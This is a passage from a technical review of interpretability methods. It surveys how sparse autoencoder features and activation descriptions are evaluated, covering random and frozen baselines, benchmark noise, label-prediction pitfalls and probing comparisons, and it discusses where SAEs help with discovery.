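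Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report a worse result for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. In three autoencoders they trained themselves, an index combining such claims with writing errors rose as reconstruction improved. However, a different language model could use the descriptions from the released autoencoders to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time, so a description can evidently be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported. The test for support is also strict, because a correct statement about what the model plans to write next would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

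Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, which can fail to credit a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the second model must guess a vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two options, but the errors for the first two are 0 and 4, which still average 2, so the description does not increase the expected reward.

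A variant, Flow-NLA, also gives the second model a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" tells the second model that the activation points right, which lowers the error. In tests on three language models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer writing errors. But its reward still doesn't measure whether the text supports the claims.

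In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added such a check, using a language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since vague claims are hard to refute. Applying it only for the last 50 of 550 rounds made the claims considerably more accurate, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a concept that they had injected into the activations.

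Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that descriptions can reveal information that a model encodes but doesn't include in its answers. They tested Qwen3-8B on identifying a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model may gain little from the descriptions.

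Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. With further training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that helped to rebuild the activation replaced details useful to an investigator. In the extreme case, a description could earn a high reward by repeating the original text word for word.

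## How discovered features are evaluated

When Skierś and colleagues tested ELROND on coloured shapes, they knew which properties varied, so they could compare the directions they found with the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct features of Stable Diffusion or a large language model, so if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a feature that seems to respond to rabbits, researchers can't check it against a known answer. They instead measure properties that good features should have, such as accurate reconstruction, and treat high scores as a sign that the features are right.

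*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight such measures into a test suite and applies it to more than 200 SAEs trained on language models. Most of the evidence about the measures comes from this suite, so that evidence concerns language models more than image generators.

### What the common measures show

Explained variance compares the SAE's reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

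explained variance = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than using h̄ for every input.

A related measure, loss recovered, puts the reconstruction into the language model and checks how well the model still predicts text:

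loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

The score compares the model's prediction error in three cases: H_orig with its own activations, H* with the reconstruction, and H₀ with zeros in place of the activations. It equals (H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H_orig), so if the errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is 7.6/8.0 = 0.95. The rise from 2.0 to 2.4 makes the model's perplexity about 1.5 times as high, but the score is still close to 1, mainly because zeros increase the error far more.

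Neither measure shows that any individual feature is meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each, without explaining anything about the model. Reconstruction can also improve while features become less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and raised k, the number of features each input can use, from 32 to 128. For rare features, the average rate at which they stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497, while the squared error of the widest SAEs improved from 1.35 to 0.89.

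This is probably because a larger k brings more features close to the cutoff for selection, where a small change in wording can push them out. The active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some features are supposed to track wording, so not every loss is a fault. But raising k, which may reduce the splitting of features, evidently also makes them less stable when the wording changes, and explained variance doesn't measure this.

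The label-prediction score tests a feature together with its automatically written label. A judge, usually a language model, reads the label and predicts which new texts will activate the feature. The score is usually the share of correct predictions.

The other common measures start from concepts that people have already labelled. Sparse probing takes labelled texts, such as reviews marked as positive or negative, and picks the k features whose average activation differs most between the two groups. It then trains a probe on those features alone. If the probe is accurate with k = 1, a single feature tracks the concept well. However, an SAE with tens of thousands of features may contain one that tracks a given concept by chance. Even probes on raw activations do fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.65 with them on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

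RAVEL tests whether changing some of a language model's features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. Researchers copy selected feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The cause score measures the intended change, the isolation score measures how well the edit preserves the other facts, and the overall score is their average. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation.

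In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise professions from texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can use gender as a shortcut. They then set the features most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced texts. Suppose this raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained on balanced texts reaches 90%. The intervention has closed half the gap between 60% and 90%, so the score is 0.5.

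In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. They zero out the features that matter most to one probe, then subtract the other probes' average drop in accuracy from that probe's drop. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' falls by 5 on average, the score is 0.15. A high score means that different features represent different classes.

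Sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP all use predefined concepts to evaluate SAEs, although the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need such concepts. These measures don't count a feature such as the one for country names in court citations unless someone has built a dataset for it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the measures examine only a fraction of each SAE's features. The scores also depend on whether the language model represents the chosen concepts. Matryoshka SAEs did well on SCR with Gemma-2-2B but had no such advantage with the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because Pythia represents professions and demographics less clearly. Label prediction doesn't need predefined concepts, but a feature can score well on it only if a language model can describe that feature in words.

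Different SAEs can also score best on different measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but separated concepts much better. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and label prediction. It also worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against combining the measures into one number.

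### How a wrong label can score 95%

Suppose a feature is active only on texts about rabbits, and a language model labels it "animals". To test the label, a researcher collects 10 texts that activate the feature and 10 random texts that don't, one of which mentions a horse. A judge using the label predicts that the feature will be active on the 10 rabbit texts and the horse text. The judge is right about 19 of the 20 texts, so the label scores 95%.

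If all 10 negative examples mention other animals, the judge gets them all wrong and the score is 50%. The correct label, "rabbits", would score 100% on both tests. With random negatives, the wrong label scores only 5 points lower than the correct one, and it could tie if the sample contained no other animals.

Testing a label on equal numbers of positive and negative examples also hides how often it wrongly predicts activity. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about rabbits, and out of 1,000 texts, one is about rabbits and 100 mention other animals. The label "animals" would predict activity on 101 texts and be right about one. Its accuracy on all 1,000 texts would still be 90%, and a label that never predicted activity would score 99.9%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns about this imbalance, which arises because most features are inactive most of the time.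 Researchers should report separately how many activations a label catches and how many of its predictions of activity are right.

A test can also leave out the label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows a language model four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asks it to pick the intruder. This measures whether the activating texts have something in common, even if that is hard to name. The paper repeats the test at different activation strengths, so the result doesn't rely only on the strongest examples. But the choice of intruder matters as much as the choice of negative examples does when testing a label. If the four texts are about rabbits and the intruder is a tax form, the intruder is easy to spot whether the feature responds to rabbits or to all animals, so the test can't distinguish the two.

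The way an intruder test is built can also leave cues that reveal the intruder. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to features of a model that predicts protein structures. The judge scored 0.343, compared with 0.2 for guessing, and such a cue accounted for about 0.03 of the judge's accuracy. In 5.8% of trials, the feature was active somewhere in the supposed intruder.

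*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) makes harder comparisons by generating pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. A feature for that attribute should change between the two images, and unrelated features should not. In the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, features matched the changes best when dictionaries were moderately wide, and very wide dictionaries could make the match worse. The method needs a list of attributes to change, so it too can test only for concepts someone has thought of.

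### A test with known features

Researchers can work around the lack of a correct answer by constructing artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features.

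In the simpler version, every direction was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a learned feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its stricter limit on the number of active features, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

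In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in about 6% of activations and others in as few as one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. SAEs that explain similar amounts of variance can therefore differ widely in how many directions they recover.

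Rarity explains part of the failure in the second version, as Peng and colleagues' theory would predict, but not the failure in the first, where no direction was rare. Because real features are correlated and these were independent, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With k = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, which still explained 77–84% of the variance.

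TopK's success may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with partly random ones on activations from Gemma-2-2B, and the partly random ones again performed nearly as well.

### Partly random autoencoders

To test the measures on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues prevented part of each SAE from learning. If a score reflects learned features, it should drop sharply. They used three baselines:

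1. In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, learns.
2. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
3. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random. The SAE can still learn activation thresholds and the directions in the decoder.

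According to the paper's headline figures, the baselines scored 0.87 for label prediction, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures come from different baselines, however. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs, were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
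| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE in sparse probing but did poorly in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder came close in causal editing but did poorly in sparse probing. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric, and the trained SAE had a clear lead in sparse probing when the probe could use five features. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

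The gaps also look larger when measured from a realistic minimum. If probing raw activations scores about 0.65, as in SAEBench, the trained SAE's 0.721 is only 0.07 higher and the soft-frozen decoder's 0.659 is barely higher. For causal editing, 0.554 is only slightly better than the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE, so the test hardly distinguished a working SAE from a broken one in that layer.

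The strength of this evidence also depends on how much the baselines can still learn. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given true feature, but it can be far more similar to one than a random direction would be. They also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31. Causal editing then fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so the scores don't depend mainly on the extra freedom.

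Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a more drastic comparison. He took a trained SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, shuffled the directions in its decoder so that each belonged to the wrong feature, and ran the tests again. He also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and the same average number of active features:

| SAE | Sparse probing, five features | Label prediction | Causal editing | SCR | TPP |
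| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Entirely random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The random SAE did worse on every test, so the measures reflect some learning. But its scores of 0.744 and 0.694 are high enough that someone without this comparison might mistake it for a mediocre trained SAE.

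Shuffling the decoder did not change the sparse probing or label prediction scores, because both depend only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak test of these scores, since the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a stronger test, and the frozen encoder did much worse on label prediction, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

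If a baseline scores well with part of the SAE frozen, that score can't be used to validate the frozen part. The trained SAE's features may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap for each measure.

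### Noise and misleading rankings

A measure can tell a trained SAE from a random one and still be too imprecise to choose between two trained SAEs. Chanin checked this for six of SAEBench's tests. He first ran each test five times on one unchanged SAE, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes choices such as which examples or features the test uses. Any difference between runs was therefore noise. From this he estimated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable:

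| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label prediction | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, removing 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, removing 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. In sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline differs from the trained SAE by 0.03, which would also be too small to trust from single runs, so their repeated runs matter. Their label-prediction scores came from single runs with 200 features each, whereas Chanin's table is based on 1,000. In a smaller experiment with 200 features, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise.

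Chanin then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Training should improve an SAE, at least until its quality levels off. But when the tests removed 500 features, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the usual setting of 10 features. A researcher relying on these scores could conclude that they should stop training early, or not train at all.

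These four SAEs differed greatly, but researchers more often want to compare small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 scores varied enough between the variants to stand out from the differences between runs and checkpoints. Four of these measured reconstruction, one measured causal editing, and two were versions of the 113-dataset probing test. For several of the remaining scores, a different variant did best from each starting point. The measures' rankings correlated moderately for the four very different SAEs (0.44 on average) but hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08).

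A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether SAEs with higher scores had recovered those features better. For sparse probing, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that the SAEs should have been able to do. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual setting. SCR's was 0.65 when removing 10 features but −0.64 when removing 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also built an ideal SAE that contained the true features and always activated the right ones. Even at SCR's usual setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Label prediction and causal editing need real language, so he couldn't check them this way.

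He recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, and found the 113-dataset version of sparse probing to be the most reliable test apart from reconstruction. The original version has five datasets, and averaging over more cancels more of the noise. If the errors were independent, going from 5 to 113 would reduce the noise by a factor of √(113/5), or nearly 5. Unlike the original, the 113-dataset version also uses cross-validation (trying several settings on held-out parts of the training data) to decide how strongly to penalise large weights in each probe, so the result depends less on one arbitrary choice.

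Even this test had trouble separating similar SAEs. Sparse probing scores can also reach a ceiling. On the artificial data, with 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test's 113 datasets are still a list of concepts, so the test is a good measure of whether an SAE has found those concepts but can't show whether the SAE's other features are real.

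### Language models that have learned nothing

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained the SAE normally but randomised the language model it was meant to explain. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained versions with three kinds of randomised versions: models before any training, models with all weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and models that kept only their trained word embeddings.

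For each SAE, a language model described 100 features. The judge then saw texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar AUROC scores. In a further control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never produced the same input twice. The score fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can give a low score when there is nothing consistent to describe.

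An SAE can learn a feature that is active on the word "rabbit" even in a random network, because the word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time and random layers can pass on enough of this information. The label "the word 'rabbit'" would be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already in the text, or even add to it. A high label score therefore shows that a feature's activity has a simple description, but not that the model learned the feature.

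Token entropy is one measure that might distinguish trained models from random ones. It is higher when a feature's activity is spread over more kinds of token. A feature active only on "rabbit" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on "rabbit", "bunny", "hare" and "hutch" has 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but generally stayed low in random models. Entropy isn't enough by itself, since it was also high for the models that received noise, but a feature with both high entropy and an accurate label is harder to attribute to the input alone.

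The result doesn't hold everywhere. In smaller Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant relays a reply from several interpretability researchers, who accept the results but attribute them partly to the labelling procedure. Harder negative examples would test that explanation.

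### Whether features help people predict a model

If a feature is interpretable, someone who has studied it should be able to predict when it will be active. Researchers first tested this with image classifiers. In a typical experiment, described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), people see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

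*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found in such a test that ordinary photos helped people more than synthetic images designed to activate the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that larger scale alone did not make units easier to understand. However, the latter study used images from the two extremes of activation in both the examples and the questions, so someone who mistook a rabbit feature for an animal feature could still do well by choosing the picture with an animal in it.

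Language models now often replace the human participants. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Terra different explanations of 1,000 SAE features and has it choose between the images in 5,000 pairs. Some explanations include reconstructed images with the feature made stronger or weaker, so the test can show whether seeing an intervention helps more than seeing further examples.

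Most people want an explanation so that they can predict the model's behaviour, which is harder than predicting a feature. Researchers call this ability to predict behaviour simulatability. A person's answer has to match the model's output, even if the output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses this rule in its study of a bird classifier, so a participant who names the right bird gets no credit for simulation if the classifier chose another.

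People can often guess a model's output without any explanation, so an explanation should be scored by how much it improves their guesses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one network to predict a model's outputs with explanations and another to do so without them, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. If the accuracies are 80% and 75%, the score is 5 percentage points. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, labelled concepts had a similarly small advantage over example images when people guessed a classifier's prediction.

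Replacing people with language models makes such studies cheaper but their results less certain. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can ignore the explanation and predict the answer from the input alone. Subtracting the score the model gets without explanations removes much of this effect. Another check is to swap in explanations from other inputs. If accuracy stays the same, the model wasn't using the explanations.

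Few of these studies let people explore a model freely, as a researcher would. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour sessions in which participants used SAE features to study text classifiers. For a classifier of news articles, they had 30 minutes to look for features associated with the prediction "Sports" or with mistakes. A session like this could end with participants predicting the classifier's output on new articles. A comparison group could make the same predictions after seeing only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

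### What a convincing evaluation needs

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. The claim that a feature in a text-to-image model represents rabbits would have to meet at least five requirements to satisfy this standard.

As a null baseline, the researcher runs the whole procedure, including the search for the best feature, on an image model with random weights and on an SAE with a frozen encoder. If either yields a "rabbit" feature with a similar score, the original score is weak evidence of what the image model has learned.

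One training run can't show whether a feature would turn up again with a different seed, so some papers train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five SAEs and five controls with random decoders, each from its own seed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports averages and standard deviations over five seeds for the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL. Repeating the test on one SAE measures only the noise in the test. Similar scores from several SAEs don't show that a feature recurs, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that SAEs can behave similarly without having the same features.

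The test images for a rabbit feature should include hard negatives, such as hares, guinea pigs, empty hutches and lawns without rabbits. They should also include rabbits in unusual settings and styles, because the feature can miss some rabbits as well as respond to things that aren't rabbits.

The researcher can test the feature by intervening on it. Strengthening the feature should make rabbits more likely to appear, and weakening it should make them less likely, without changing much else. The researcher should compare this with an equally large change in a random direction and with no change. The RAVEL scores near 0.5 show why the comparison with no change matters.

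In **held-out prediction**, the researcher predicts in writing which prompts and starting noises will activate the feature, and what each intervention will do, before generating new images. Someone who hasn't seen the feature's strongest examples then scores the results. If a feature labeled "rabbits" is also active on hares, the label was too narrow, and the revised label must be tested on another set of new images.

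## Known and unknown concepts: what the comparisons show

Even a feature that passes all these tests is useful only if it helps someone do a job better than a simpler method would. Comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods have produced conflicting results. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that most of the conflict is explained by whether the concept is an input to the task or its output. SAEs tend to do worse than simple methods when the concept is an input, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", and better when it is the output, as in "Which concepts predict how many people click on a headline?"

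An unknown concept, in this sense, is one that the researcher can't name beforehand as the answer to the question. It may still be a familiar idea, as when a researcher knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. The concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero were new even to grandmasters, which is much rarer.

### Concepts chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of SAEs as detectors on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and others on the SAE features computed from those activations.

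The researchers expected SAEs to help when there were few examples, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental patterns in thousands of activations, and a probe that uses only a few meaningful features might be less likely to do so. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but no combination of SAE probes and ordinary methods consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for exposing spurious correlations and poor datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

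Peng and colleagues think this was predictable, because an SAE's reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activations do. But discarding irrelevant information can improve a classifier. The experiment suggests that SAEs also discard relevant information, or that the ordinary probes weren't overfitting much.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both concept detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. The tests used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test included hard negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For a concept about bridges over rivers, a hard negative might be a text about the card game bridge.

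For most of the steering methods, they added a multiple of a direction w to the activations, h + αw, while the model answered an ordinary request. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: expressing the concept (c), following the request (r) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any answer with a zero gets 0. This prevents a method from winning by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the user asked.

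Telling the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. For detection, the difference between the average activations of the two groups of texts was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive on either task, although the concepts should have suited them because they were automatic descriptions of SAE features. If a description was wrong, however, the benchmark tested the feature on a concept it didn't track, so a low score can result from a wrong description as well as a poor feature.

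Later results are more favourable to SAEs. Peng and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues, who found that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features, and Cywiński and Deja, who used SAEs to remove concepts from diffusion models. They also cite evidence that SAEs compare better when cost is taken into account. Peng and colleagues therefore claim only that the advantage of SAEs lies elsewhere, not that SAEs are useless for known concepts.

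### The decision at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs before testing them on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) described the results in a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, some of which included jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training). They also made harmful-looking requests innocuous, for instance by asking only for a word count of the request. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

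Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The researchers had expected SAE probes to do better on that data, because a few well-chosen features should capture harmful intent without the accidental details of the training set. But probes that used the single best SAE feature did worse than the linear probes. With five or more features, SAE probes came close to the linear probes on familiar data but transferred less well to unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it.

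The SAEs did help reveal that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. They acknowledged that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, at least in the short term, and the probing experiment was only one reason. Other groups had reported poor results from using SAEs for probing, steering and unlearning, known faults such as absorption had accumulated, and SAEs had beaten strong alternatives mostly on narrow tasks. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained failures, and recommended more work on their fundamental limitations.

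In a comment on the post, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not how good the SAEs were. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe that used a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary one. In his view, a negative result would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

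A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should work on tasks people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE failed to learn it. Another participant suggested that the SAE may instead have found one of the model's own concepts, which closely resembles harmful intent but differs from the benchmark's definition. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would test this better, because the correct answers would come from the model's behaviour.

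Marks and the DeepMind team also differed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in dealing with a known problem when no labelled data can isolate it. For example, a classifier of professions may rely on gender, and someone without gender labels could still switch off the features that appear to represent gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well in that case. The example still fits neither of Peng and colleagues' two categories, because the concept is known but labelled examples are missing.

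### Concepts as answers

The main evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool comes from HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers who wrote *Position* had developed earlier. It looks for concepts in a collection of texts that predict some outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and an SAE learns features from these lists.
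2. A statistical procedure selects the features that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model describes each selected feature, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests attract more readers".

According to Peng and colleagues, an SAE-based method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than skipping the SAE, asking a language model directly, or using topic models or short phrases. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful. But these results describe the texts, not the inner workings of a generative model.

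The researcher can check such a hypothesis without the SAE. A person or a language model reads the headlines and marks those about protests, and their readership is then compared with that of the others. A feature that was active on only half of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but the check would still cover all of them. Peng and colleagues argue that this is why unreliable features do more harm in detection than in discovery.

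The check needs new data. If an SAE has 1,000 features and none is related to readership, about 50 will pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. Someone who selects those 50 and tests them on the same headlines will confirm most of them. Even on new headlines, a hypothesis about protests can pass because of an omitted concept, such as anger, that often accompanies protests.

Peng and colleagues' other main example is a study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model to write a rhyming couplet. Its first line ended in "grab it" and its second in "rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" in advance or only when it reached the end of the second line. They found that a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active immediately after the first line. Further interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned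 the rhyme.

Researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One feature represented a final digit of 5, and another represented sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. Together these gave 95. Few people would have put the second feature on a list of concepts to search for.

Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs that predicts a later layer's output from an earlier layer. The examples show that researchers can use such features to form an explanation and then support it with an intervention. They don't show how often the method fails, or whether another method would have led to the same explanation. For instance, once researchers suspect that a model plans its rhymes, they could test the idea without an SAE by training a probe to predict the last word.

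### What image generators leave out

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to find things that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and used the captions as prompts for four generators trained on it: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then ran the real and generated images through DINOv2, the image encoder that Mencattini and colleagues studied, and through an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features.

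The study therefore uses another network to examine finished pictures. It doesn't examine the generators' activations, so it can show that a generator omits something but not how the omission arises.

For each feature k, they compared its strength in the two sets of images:

δ(k) = p′ₖ / (pₖ + p′ₖ)

Here p′ₖ measures how strongly the concept is present in the generated images and pₖ how strongly it is present in the real ones. A δ of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, so one measure must be more than nine times the other, though the concept need not appear in nine times as many images. They also write δ as a sigmoid of the difference between the average activations, where the cutoffs correspond to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2.

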